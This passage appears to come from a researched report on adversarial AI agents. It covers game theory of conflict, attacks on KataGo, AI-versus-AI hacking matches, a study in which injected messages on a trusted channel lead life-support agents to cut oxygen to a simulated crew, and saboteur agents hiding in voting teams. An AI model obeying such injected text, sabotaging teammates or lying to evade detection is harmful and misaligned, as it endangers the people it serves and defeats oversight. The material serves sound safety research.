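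Convergence can also fail if the game keeps changing. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) constructs a zero-sum game whose payoffs change on a regular schedule while the equilibrium stays the same. The optimistic multiplicative weights method doesn't reach that equilibrium. The extra-gradient method does better in such games. An agent using it takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then uses that slope to make its real step. Weekly paydays that change what the accounts hold would also change payoffs on a regular schedule, but they would move the equilibrium too.

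The convergence theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas assumes that both agents use the optimistic rule, but a protector can't choose its opponent's learning rule. A protector that knows the payoffs can keep to the equilibrium odds and has little need to learn.

### Owners and intruders

Cycling comes from pure opposition, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When fighting hurts both sides, adaptation can instead lead them to a lasting arrangement. The standard model is the hawk-dove game from evolutionary biology, in which two animals, or two agents, compete for a prize worth 20. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by 100. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares the prize with another dove. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets an average of (20 − 100)/2 = −40. The table shows the payoffs to the agent choosing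 the row.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −40 | 20 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 |

Let p be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk gets 20 − 60p on average and a dove gets 10 − 10p. The two are equal when p = 1/5. If hawks rise to 30%, a hawk gets 2 and a dove gets 7, so doves multiply or some hawks become doves. If hawks fall to 10%, a hawk gets 14 and a dove gets 9, so the share of hawks rises again.

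John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group that does something else fares worse. Fighting 20% of the time meets this condition in hawk-dove, even though it gives everyone an average payoff of 8, and a population of doves would average 10.

If one agent in each meeting owns the prize, the other is an intruder, and both know which is which, owners and intruders can adapt separately. Suppose owners still fight 20% of the time but intruders drift up to 25%. An owner now gets 5 from fighting and 7.5 from yielding, so owners fight less. That makes fighting more attractive to intruders, which makes owners yield still more. The mixture that was stable in a single population is unstable here, and even the smallest difference between the roles grows until one side always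 fights and the other always yields. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that when opponents always have distinct roles, no strategy that randomises within a role can be evolutionarily stable.

The familiar convention is that the owner keeps the prize. An intruder that fights anyway gets −40 instead of 0, and an owner that shares gets 10 instead of 20, so neither has a reason to deviate. An agent that is the owner half the time averages 10 with no injuries, compared with 8 from the random mixture.

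AI agents that can tell owner from intruder might therefore stop fighting without an agreement or outside enforcement. But the opposite convention, in which the owner always gives way, is just as stable. If both roles adapt in the same way, the role that was more willing to fight at the start wins. A developer that trains protectors to avoid confrontation could push them into the second convention, where the fighting stops because they let every intruder take the user's account.

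The owner's convention also depends on intruders knowing that they are intruders. Suppose a share m of them wrongly believe that they own the prize and fight for it. An owner then gets 20 − 60m by fighting and 10 − 10m by yielding, so it should fight only if m is below 20%. Two agents told to work on the same files might each have reason to believe that they are the owner. Clear records of who controls what could prevent more of these fights than training agents to be gentle.

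None of this works if losing a fight does too little harm. With a prize worth 20 and an injury that subtracts 10, two hawks get an average of 5 each, and fighting is the better choice against both hawks and doves. A program that loses a fight can often restart from a copy, unlike an animal that dies of its wounds. Software agents playing hawk-dove may therefore never settle into a convention unless someone makes defeat harmful to the agent or its principal. However, agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other later, so even a fight that does little immediate damage may hurt them more than it seems to.

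### Two agents pulling at one answer

In the games so far, each agent controls its own choice, but language-model agents often work on the same thing, such as a document that both revise. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses a simple version in which two agents take turns adjusting the same list of numbers, each toward its own target. The agents are small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained to carry out gradient steps on a linear regression problem given in their prompt.

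Suppose a buyer's agent wants the price in a draft contract to be 100 and a seller's agent wants 200. At each turn, an agent moves the price by a small fraction of the remaining gap to its target. If both pull equally hard, the price settles near 150. If the seller's agent pulls three times as hard, it settles near 175. Cosentino and colleagues call this a biased equilibrium. The agents don't circle as they did in the xy game, because both are pulling on the same price and each agent's pull weakens as the price nears its target.

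With many numbers, an agent can pull harder in some directions than in others, depending on the examples in its prompt. Let the matrices S_W and S_U record these strengths for the first and second agents, and let Δ be the difference between the second agent's target and the first's. With small steps, the second agent ends up about |(S_W + S_U)⁻¹ S_W Δ| from its target, and the first ends up about |(S_W + S_U)⁻¹ S_U Δ| from its own. Each agent therefore misses by most in the directions where the other pulls harder. Both errors grow in proportion to the gap between the targets.

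One agent can still reach its goal exactly. In the price example, the seller's agent does this if it closes the whole remaining gap at every turn, which returns the price to 200 each time. The buyer's agent then pulls the price down a little on its own turns but never gets it to 100, unless it also closes the whole gap at each turn. In that case, the price jumps between 100 and 200 forever.

For longer lists the condition is

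(I − ηS_U) S_W Δ = 0,

where η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. The vector S_W Δ is the direction in which the first agent pushes the list away from the second agent's target. The second agent has to undo that push completely in one turn, but in every other direction it can pull as gently as it likes. For the first agent to be left short, ηS_W Δ must also differ from Δ, which rules out the case where it closes its own gap in one turn. If the second agent only roughly meets the condition, it misses its target by a correspondingly small amount.

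The second agent can use this to sabotage the first if it knows the first agent's target and the strengths of its pulls. Cosentino and colleagues ran the attack 100 times in each of three settings, in which the targets were at right angles, opposite, or differed in scale. The attacker's error fell to almost zero, while the victim's stayed well above zero. They got the same result when they replaced the small transformers with GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI.

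The GPT-5-mini test is limited because the model only had to do arithmetic correctly. The prompt gave it the formula for the gradient and all the numbers, and a separate program applied the step. An agent that revises a contract might refuse to continue, offer a compromise or notice that the other side keeps undoing its changes, and none of these is a gradient step. Cosentino and colleagues limit their claims to linear regression and present the work as a source of hypotheses about real agents.

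They also show that a helper can bring the first agent to its exact target in one round without being told the target. The first agent moves predictably toward its target, and the helper knows how strongly it pulls, so the helper can calculate the target from the size and direction of a single move. A saboteur could make the same calculation to learn what it has to prevent.

### Opponents trained against each other

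Developers often improve agents by training them against opponents that are also improving. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, a well-known early example, teams of simulated hiders and seekers learned only from winning and losing. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers brought ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders began to lock the ramps away before the game started. The seekers then learned to ride on top of boxes, so the hiders locked the boxes too. The sequence ended when the agents found no further tricks in that small world, but this doesn't establish that they had reached an equilibrium.

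Later in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league of its past and current versions. This is a practical use of averaging. A strategy that beats only the latest version may lose to an older one, and training against the league exposes such losses.

Even very strong players can remain far from equilibrium. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. A player at equilibrium would not have this weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. After KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, a new attacker won 91% of the time. A program trained for nine rounds against successive attackers still lost 81% of its games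 to a new one, and a program with a different type of neural network lost 78%.

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest between language-model agents that try to persuade one another. In a simplified model of New York City, 150 Blue agents try to reach assigned destinations without passing any billboards, while 100 Red agents try to talk them into routes that pass billboards, to earn advertising revenue. A Blue agent doesn't know whether the agent giving it directions is Blue or Red.

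All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each round, the researchers label the recorded journeys as desirable or undesirable and use a larger model to expand them to 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples. They then retrain the Blue and Red agents separately to make desirable behavior more likely and undesirable behavior less likely, and run the city again. The table shows the results for the 150 Blue agents before training and in three later rounds.

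| | Arrived, no billboard | Arrived, passed a billboard | Lost, no billboard | Lost, passed a billboard | Arrived in total | Passed a billboard in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 43 | 10 | 71 | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Round 5 | 24 | 59 | 8 | 59 | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Round 8 | 36 | 31 | 8 | 75 | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Round 10 | 27 | 59 | 9 | 55 | 57.3% | 76.0% |

The Blue agents reached their destinations most often in round 10. They avoided billboards best in round 8, but slightly fewer of them arrived in that round than before training. Of the 17 additional arrivals in round 10, 16 were agents that had passed a billboard on the way. Training had therefore made the agents better at finding their destinations but hardly better at getting there without passing a billboard.

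Part of the variation may be chance. With 150 agents, a percentage near 50 typically varies by about four points between runs, even if nothing has changed. The success rate fell to 42.0% in round 3, rose to 55.3% in round 5 and fell back to 44.7% in rounds 6 to 8. The best of several noisy rounds will look like progress even if there is no trend.

Sinha and colleagues report that Blue agents turned down more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go to a billboard, yet about three quarters of the Blue agents passed one anyway. In a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of the agents that rejected a bad suggestion still ended up manipulated. Agents that met one Red agent passed a billboard 56.6% of the time, compared with 94.8% for those that met several. Persistence probably helps the Red agents, but Blue agents that wander longer also meet more Red agents and pass more billboards,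 so these figures don't isolate the effect of persuasion.

The high refusal rate is also less impressive because the Blue agents rejected most good advice too. Before training, they rejected 93.5% of the bad suggestions and 88.2% of the helpful ones from other Blue agents. By round 10, the figures were 92.7% and 83.5%, so they had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, mostly by accepting more of the helpful suggestions.

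Sinha and colleagues describe the result as partial co-evolution and do not claim that the two sides converged. Ten rounds are too few to distinguish slow improvement from a cycle. The design might even encourage cycling, because each round's recordings replace the previous round's, and the agents learn only from their latest encounters. Training against a league of past opponents would be one remedy. Placing the Blue agents from round 10 among the Red agents from rounds 1 to 9 would also help show whether they had improved, since improved agents should hold up against all of them.

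## How well AI agents protect people under attack

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, expects protective AI to keep beating dangerous AI. He argued this in a 2019 public exchange with other researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. They were discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to resist shutdown and seek power. The last of LeCun's five reasons not to fear this was that a second machine, built only to neutralise a dangerous one, "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. Tony Zador, who had written an article on the subject with LeCun, added that people might build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the dangerous kind, which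 would make killing people a risky plan.

LeCun gave a shorter version in a later interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, calling the contest "my good AI against your bad AI". He argued that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which the good systems would lack if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that American police coexist with a heavily armed public. Recent incidents with rogue agents have not changed his mind. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

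The argument from specialisation is weaker than it looks because attackers can specialise too. KataGo, a program highly specialised for Go, lost to an attacker that had specialised in beating it. Specialisation helps the side that knows more about what it will face, and protectors often face saboteurs they have never seen.

Stuart Russell, another participant in the exchange, called the proposal for protector robots "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and might have the wrong goals themselves. LeCun answered that they would resemble police, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people. This answer works only if the defenders stay within their jurisdiction, which Russell had no reason to assume.

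A different reply is that attack may be easier than defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) summarise this case in *Cybersecurity AI* before disputing it. A defender has to stop every method of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Repairs are expensive and slow, especially in places such as hospitals. The defender also has to be reliable and keep the system running while it works, against an attacker that can fail often and try again.

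If each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defender that halves the success rate of each attempt only lowers this to about 63%. If attackers can easily make this many attempts, LeCun's condition of similar computing resources would not be enough to protect the defender.

### AI teams that attack and defend at once

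Balassone and colleagues tested this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for computer security. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. For 15 minutes, one agent on each team tried to repair its team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

The result depends on what counts as a successful defence. The table counts the 46 teams, two for each match.

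| What the team had to achieve | Teams that did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: get into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: repair at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: repair a flaw and keep all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: do both and keep the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition of success, defence succeeds almost twice as often as attack, a statistically significant difference. The advantage disappears when the defender must also keep its services running. Defending agents often broke something that had worked by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. For a person who depends on the machine, this damage may be as bad as an attack.

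Under the two stricter definitions, attacks succeed slightly more often than defences, but the difference is not statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but 46 teams are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the data are compatible with a defence success rate anywhere from about 4 percentage points above the attack rate to 30 points below it.

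A machine's owner might care most about whether anyone got in. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, but not the other 33 (72%). The defence may not have protected all 33, because some attackers never found a flaw, and in a few cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the attack failed because of the defence, a mistake or inaction. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything and all services stayed up.

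The short time limit and unequal access may also have helped the defenders. They started with full control of their own machines, while the attackers had only a network address and 15 minutes, which is little time for an attack with several stages. Only one team in 46 gained complete control of the other's machine. Outside a competition, an attacker can usually keep trying for longer.

The two first-named researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, the software that ran the agents. People sometimes had to redirect agents that had gone off course. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar contests between different models, with the model alias1 playing against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Ties were the most common result, at 40–50% of matches. The benchmark's developers interpret this as comparable skill, but two weak attackers would also tie.

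The Hack The Box matches met LeCun's condition of similar resources, since the same model played both sides, yet the attackers still got into more than a quarter of the machines. The defenders, though, were general models instructed to defend, not systems built only for defense.

### A life-support agent under persuasion

An attacker that can persuade a protector to abandon its task doesn't need to defeat it. Most working agents can't prevent this by ignoring all messages, because information they need may arrive through the same channel as the attacker's messages.

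In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) studied an agent that runs the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat with four crew members, who cannot leave or rescue themselves. The agent's instructions give it the standing duty of keeping the crew alive and able to work. The simulator, BioSim, comes from research at NASA. The habitat stays healthy by default, so life support deteriorates only if the agent's commands cause it.

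The agent works in four-hour shifts called watches, up to 24 in all, and has to read a communications channel in each one. During the first six watches, the channel carries only true readings from the habitat. From the seventh on, the same readings come with messages that argue, over successive watches, that keeping the crew alive is not this agent's task.

The attacker can write messages but can't falsify sensor readings or operate any equipment, so the agent still sees the real condition of the air and the crew and can switch the equipment back on at any time. For the crew to die, the agent usually has to keep life support off for several watches while reading reports that they are suffocating.

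Habdank ran 893 episodes with eleven model versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An automated review removed episodes with technical faults, leaving 720 from ten of the versions. In 35 of those episodes, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off.

Some of the 720 episodes had no attack and others had a harmless request, so the whole-crew deaths do not amount to a 5% failure rate. The main results cover the 288 episodes with the lethal attack. In 90 of them the agent issued a shutdown, meaning it cut power to at least one of the two units that remove carbon dioxide or to the unit that makes oxygen. Life support was still off at the end of 61 episodes, and the whole crew had died in 30. The other five whole-crew deaths came from a variant of the attack that did not request any change to life support. In 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent shut life support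 down. One crew member died in one of those episodes, because the simulator gives each crew member a small random chance of dying even in good air.

#### How much the agent trusted the channel

Habdank varied how the agent's instructions described the channel. The instructions said that a trusted channel carried the agent's own commission, which it should treat as its assignment, and that a peer channel carried messages from a peer. They described an untrusted channel as text of unverified origin that was not an order. If the channel was unlabelled, the agent had to judge it for itself. The table shows how many episodes with the lethal attack included a shutdown.

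| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabelled | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | not run | 0 of 24 | not run |

These totals combine episodes with different attacks and two versions of the instructions, so they are better evidence about the effect of a message's channel than about the models' relative safety. The effect is clearest for Grok 4.7, which shut down life support in all six episodes when a message came as its commission and in none of six when identical text came from a peer. In one refusal, it wrote that the text "has no command badge".

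Claude Sonnet 5 issued no shutdown in 13 episodes across the trusted, peer and untrusted channels. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 issued shutdowns in five of ten episodes, and none of those shutdowns led to a death. Haiku's results can't be used to compare channels because a configuration error had removed the line that introduced the attack text.

A saboteur that can choose its channel will look for one the protector trusts. The thief in the two-account example would do better to write from the owner's email address than from its own. An agent that ignores strangers may therefore still be easy to turn against the people it protects, although Habdank's study doesn't estimate how hard it is to get into a trusted channel.

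#### Off, on and off again

Many of the agents went back and forth between doing their duty and abandoning it. Of the 90 agents that shut down life support, half (45) later turned it back on. Of those 45, 26 then cut the power again, and 16 still had it off at the end. One GPT-5.6 agent restored the equipment at watch 19 because "crew survival requires corrective action", shut it down again at watch 20 and never turned it back on.

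GPT-5.6 agents reversed a life support shutdown in 39 of 48 episodes, and Grok agents in only 1 of 36. Air quality seems to have influenced the GPT-5.6 agents. When life support was off, they restored it in 20% of watches if the last carbon dioxide reading was in the upper two thirds of the range, and in 7% if it was in the lowest third. But the messages continued, and many of the agents went back to the shutdown, sticking with neither their duty nor the attacker's assignment.

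Grok agents seem to have followed the channel's messages instead. The variant attack eventually included an explicit instruction to keep life support on, and all 17 restorations by Grok agents under this attack came in the watch when that instruction arrived. Messages from the same channel thus led Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 to shut life support down and later to restore it. A test that checked only whether agents restored life support would count this as self-correction.

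The crew's survival depends on how long a shutdown lasts. In one set of 17 episodes on the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 agents shut down life support in 16, but it was still off at the end of only one, and the whole crew never died. In another set, life support was off at the end of 15 of 16 episodes, and the whole crew died in seven. The instructions, the attack and the mix of GPT-5.6 variants all differed between the two sets, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

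In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent first cut life support before any message had named the equipment. A filter that searched incoming text for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block by then. Habdank recommends checking each action against the agent's standing duties when the agent takes it. He also argues that the people who deploy an agent should decide, outside the model, which channels may change its duties, and that retrieved text should never be able to cancel a duty whose violation can't be undone.

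An agent can often check the attacker's claims for itself. If another station had taken over life support, as some messages claimed, its actions would show up in the habitat's readings. The claim that the crew isn't real is harder to test, because the readings would look the same either way. For that case, Habdank suggests putting the burden of proof on whoever says the people don't matter.

#### A harmless request for comparison

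Some agents might follow any instruction on a trusted channel, while others might refuse only when lives are at stake. To distinguish them, Habdank also ran a control attack that asked the agent to skip a redundant check. The agent normally read the channel twice in each watch and compared the two copies. Skipping the second reading had no physical effect.

If agents gave human life special protection, they would have refused the lethal request more often than the harmless one. No model did so to a statistically significant degree on any channel. On the trusted channel, 13 of the 17 GPT-5.6 agents that received the lethal messages ended at least one watch with life support off, while 5 of the 17 that received the harmless request skipped the check.

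The 13-to-5 comparison is not strong evidence that GPT-5.6 values a routine check above four lives. Habdank made about 100 comparisons of this kind, and this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. Including shutdowns that the agent reversed within the same watch brings the count to 16 of 17 and makes the difference significant even after the correction, but a skipped check can't be reversed in that way. By the end of the episode the difference was gone, with life support off in one case and the check skipped in three.

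The two requests differed in more than their consequences. The agent could compare the claim about the check with its own instructions, but it could not verify some of the claims in the lethal attack. Habdank had also spent longer refining the lethal messages. For models that refused both requests every time, such as Claude Sonnet 5, the comparison does not show how they value life. The experiment does show that the authority of a message mattered far more than the consequences of obeying it.

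#### Newer models and the limits of the test

GPT-6 did much better than GPT-5.6. Under the same instructions and the same attack on the trusted channel, GPT-6 agents shut down life support once in 33 episodes, while GPT-5.6 agents did so 16 times in 17. The GPT-6 agent that shut it down restored it in the next watch. Another GPT-6 agent guessed that the messages would ask for a shutdown before they had mentioned any equipment, and replied, "I will not shut down life support for the four living crew."

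Grok 4.7 improved much less. On the trusted channel, it shut down life support in every episode and kept it off until the end. At least one crew member died in five of six episodes. The whole crew died in only two of the six, compared with seven of eight for Grok 4.6 with the same instructions. But Grok 4.7 tended to act later, which left less time for the air to become fatal before the episode ended.

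Habdank tested the new models with attacks that had defeated their predecessors, without adapting them to the new models. GPT-6 may be more robust in general, or it may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. KataGo, for example, was still vulnerable to new attacks after it was trained against a known one. The attacks that had kept GPT-5.6 in compliance longest were never tried on GPT-6.

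The attacker in the habitat replayed fixed messages in a fixed order, whatever the agent did. A saboteur that could read the agent's replies might have found arguments that worked on the agents that refused. However, the messages had already gone through a long selection for what worked, mostly against Grok models, so the success rates don't represent attacks in general. This selection may also make Grok look worse than the other models.

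In the reasoning that Habdank could record, Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation before the attack began in 54 of 72 episodes, and Grok 4.6 did so in 11 of 140. Five of the six Grok 4.7 agents that shut down life support on the trusted channel had done this. Agents might accept the attacker's assignment because they believe no one will die. But that belief can't explain the shutdowns without the trusted channel, because five of the six Grok 4.7 agents on the peer channel had also called their surroundings a simulation, and none of those five shut anything down. Habdank had no recorded reasoning for GPT-5.6 or the Claude models.

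The study is also a preprint by a single author. Most conditions had 6 to 20 episodes, and an agent that never fails in six episodes could still have a true failure rate as high as 39%. One of the models under test, a version of Grok 4.7, reviewed the episodes and excluded faulty ones, though Habdank found no sign that it had favoured itself.

This evidence bears only partly on LeCun's argument, because the habitat agents were general models and the attacker started with access to a channel that some of them had orders to trust. But a defensive machine also needs a source of instructions, and an attacker that reaches that source may not need as much computing power as the defender.

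### Agents that bargain for people

A person may need protection from a bad deal as well as an attack. When two agents negotiate a sale, both principals can gain, but every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of what happens when one side has a stronger agent.

Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. A Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

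Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants did not know about this difference.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

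The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run, a split that could easily arise by chance.

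People whose agents bargained for them had little to compare their results with. A seller who got $38 for a broken bike couldn't know that another agent would have got $65, and $38 sounds fair enough. The crew in the habitat would notice bad air, and the person with two accounts would notice if one were empty, but a poor bargain leaves no such sign, so people whose agents bargain badly may see no reason to replace them.

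Telling the agent to bargain aggressively didn't help either. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for those, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sale prices for sellers, and buyers who gave it didn't pay significantly less.

Anthropic did not design the Project Deal market to be especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and every agent was a Claude model. Companies that deal with strangers would have more reason to deceive or manipulate the other side's agent, for example by planting instructions in an item's description. Project Deal shows that a weaker agent can cost the person it represents money even when nobody is trying to sabotage it.

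## What a hidden saboteur does to a group of agents

Several agents can protect a person better than one because they can check each other's work, but a saboteur can also hide among them. In the games of guarding and pursuit, everyone knew who the attacker was. A saboteur that passes for a colleague reads the team's messages, votes on its decisions and writes reports that the others rely on. The honest agents have to identify it from its behavior while they are working with it.

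Suppose the person with two accounts hires four agents to watch the accounts. Each agent reports every night whether a given payment was genuine. One of the four secretly works for the thief.

### Suspecting one agent in four

Half of the saboteur's reports are false. Honest agents make mistakes, so 5% of their reports are also false. Each agent starts with a 1/4 chance of being the saboteur, or odds of 1 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is the saboteur than if it is honest.

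A false report is ten times as likely from the saboteur as from an honest agent. If the bank's records prove that agent A made a false report, the odds that A is the saboteur become 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. After a second false report, they are 100 to 3, or 97%. Each true report only cuts the odds roughly in half, so after one false report, A needs four true ones in a row to bring the probability below the original 25%.

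If the team expels A after the first false report, there is a 23% chance that A was honest and the saboteur remains. The table shows how this affects a team that decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote and breaks ties with a coin toss, assuming its members make mistakes independently.

| What the team does | Chance that it expels an honest agent | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four agents | none | 3.9% |
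| Expels A after one false report | 23% | 1.7% |
| Expels A after two false reports | 3% | 0.85% |

Expelling A after one false report is better than doing nothing, but waiting for a second false report halves the errors that remain. The drawback is that the saboteur stays on the team for a few more nights. The vote also doesn't reflect all the damage from a mistaken expulsion. When a team expels an honest agent, it loses whatever only that agent knew, and it will probably stop looking for the saboteur because it thinks it has found it.

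These numbers are for a team that knows it has a saboteur. If there is only a one in ten chance that it has one, the probability that A is the saboteur starts at 2.5% and rises to 20% after one false report and 72% after two. A team that expels agents after a single false report would then be wrong four times out of five.

Often the agents have no bank records and must rely on each other's word. If A says a payment was genuine and B says it wasn't, each has a 42% chance of being the saboteur. If C then sides with B, the chance that A is the saboteur rises to 76%, almost as high as if bank records had proved A wrong. Comparing reports this way works only because the other agents report independently. A second saboteur could back up the first and turn suspicion on an honest agent.

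A clever saboteur can also lie less often. If only 5% of its reports are false, its record looks exactly like an honest agent's, and the team can't use Bayes' rule to tell them apart. The team has then limited how often the saboteur lies, but the saboteur still chooses which lies to tell, and one false report on the night of a large theft may be enough.

### How many traitors a group can withstand

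Computer scientists have studied a related problem since around 1980, in which some parts of a system fail and send conflicting information to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates it with generals besieging a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

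With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. A group with m traitors therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members, so one traitor can defeat a group of three.

To see why, suppose that the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and is lying about the order, or the commander is a traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 was ordered to retreat and has to obey for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

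A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of his own order and the two reported to him. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report their orders truthfully, so they all have the same three orders and reach the same decision. This takes nine messages. The corresponding method for two traitors among seven generals takes 156, because the lieutenants also have to check each other's accounts of what they were told.

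The four agents watching the accounts are just enough to tolerate one saboteur. If they expel an honest agent by mistake, two honest agents are left with the saboteur, like the two loyal generals with their traitor.

Lamport and colleagues show that signatures nobody can forge or alter remove the limit, so the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. The two lieutenants can show each other the signed orders they received. If the commander signed two conflicting orders, they know he is the traitor, and both can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating.

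A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. If the saboteur sends everyone the same signed false report, the honest agents will all agree on who sent it, and they may all believe it. Lamport and colleagues likewise note that when a sensor is faulty, their method ensures only that every processor uses the same reading.

### Why the bound does not carry over to persuasive agents

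When the two-thirds bound is met, a method for reaching agreement exists, but the loyal generals have to follow it exactly, and agents built on language models often don't. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other agents tried to prevent agreement. By the classical bound, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven traitors. With only two or four traitors, the agents agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed.

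Anand and Pappas then added a fixed filter. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, a program removed as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were traitors. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100%. The filter also worked when it was set for six traitors and there were fewer or none. But these traitors had instructions to push toward the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, is very small, and each of these figures comes from only ten runs.

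Agents can fail to agree even without a traitor. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran 600 trials without traitors on two somewhat larger models. Only 41.6% ended in valid agreement, meaning that all the agents settled on a number that one of them had started with. Telling the better model that there might be traitors lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

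When Berdoz and colleagues added real traitors, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. This is only partly reassuring, because the traitors were instructed to prevent agreement. A saboteur working for a thief would instead want the group to agree quickly that the payment was genuine.

Persuasion creates a deeper problem, because the bound assumes that loyal generals stay loyal. A group of seven agents can withstand two saboteurs, but if the saboteurs convince one honest agent to repeat their claims, the group effectively has three and would need ten members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when attacks spread from agent to agent, the number of compromised agents keeps changing. A fixed program can still carry out the voting and relaying, as the filter did, so the survey goes too far in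 concluding that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of such agents. But no such program can stop an agent from being persuaded to vote honestly for the wrong answer.

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this either, because a traitor can lie about how confident it is (*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, 2026).

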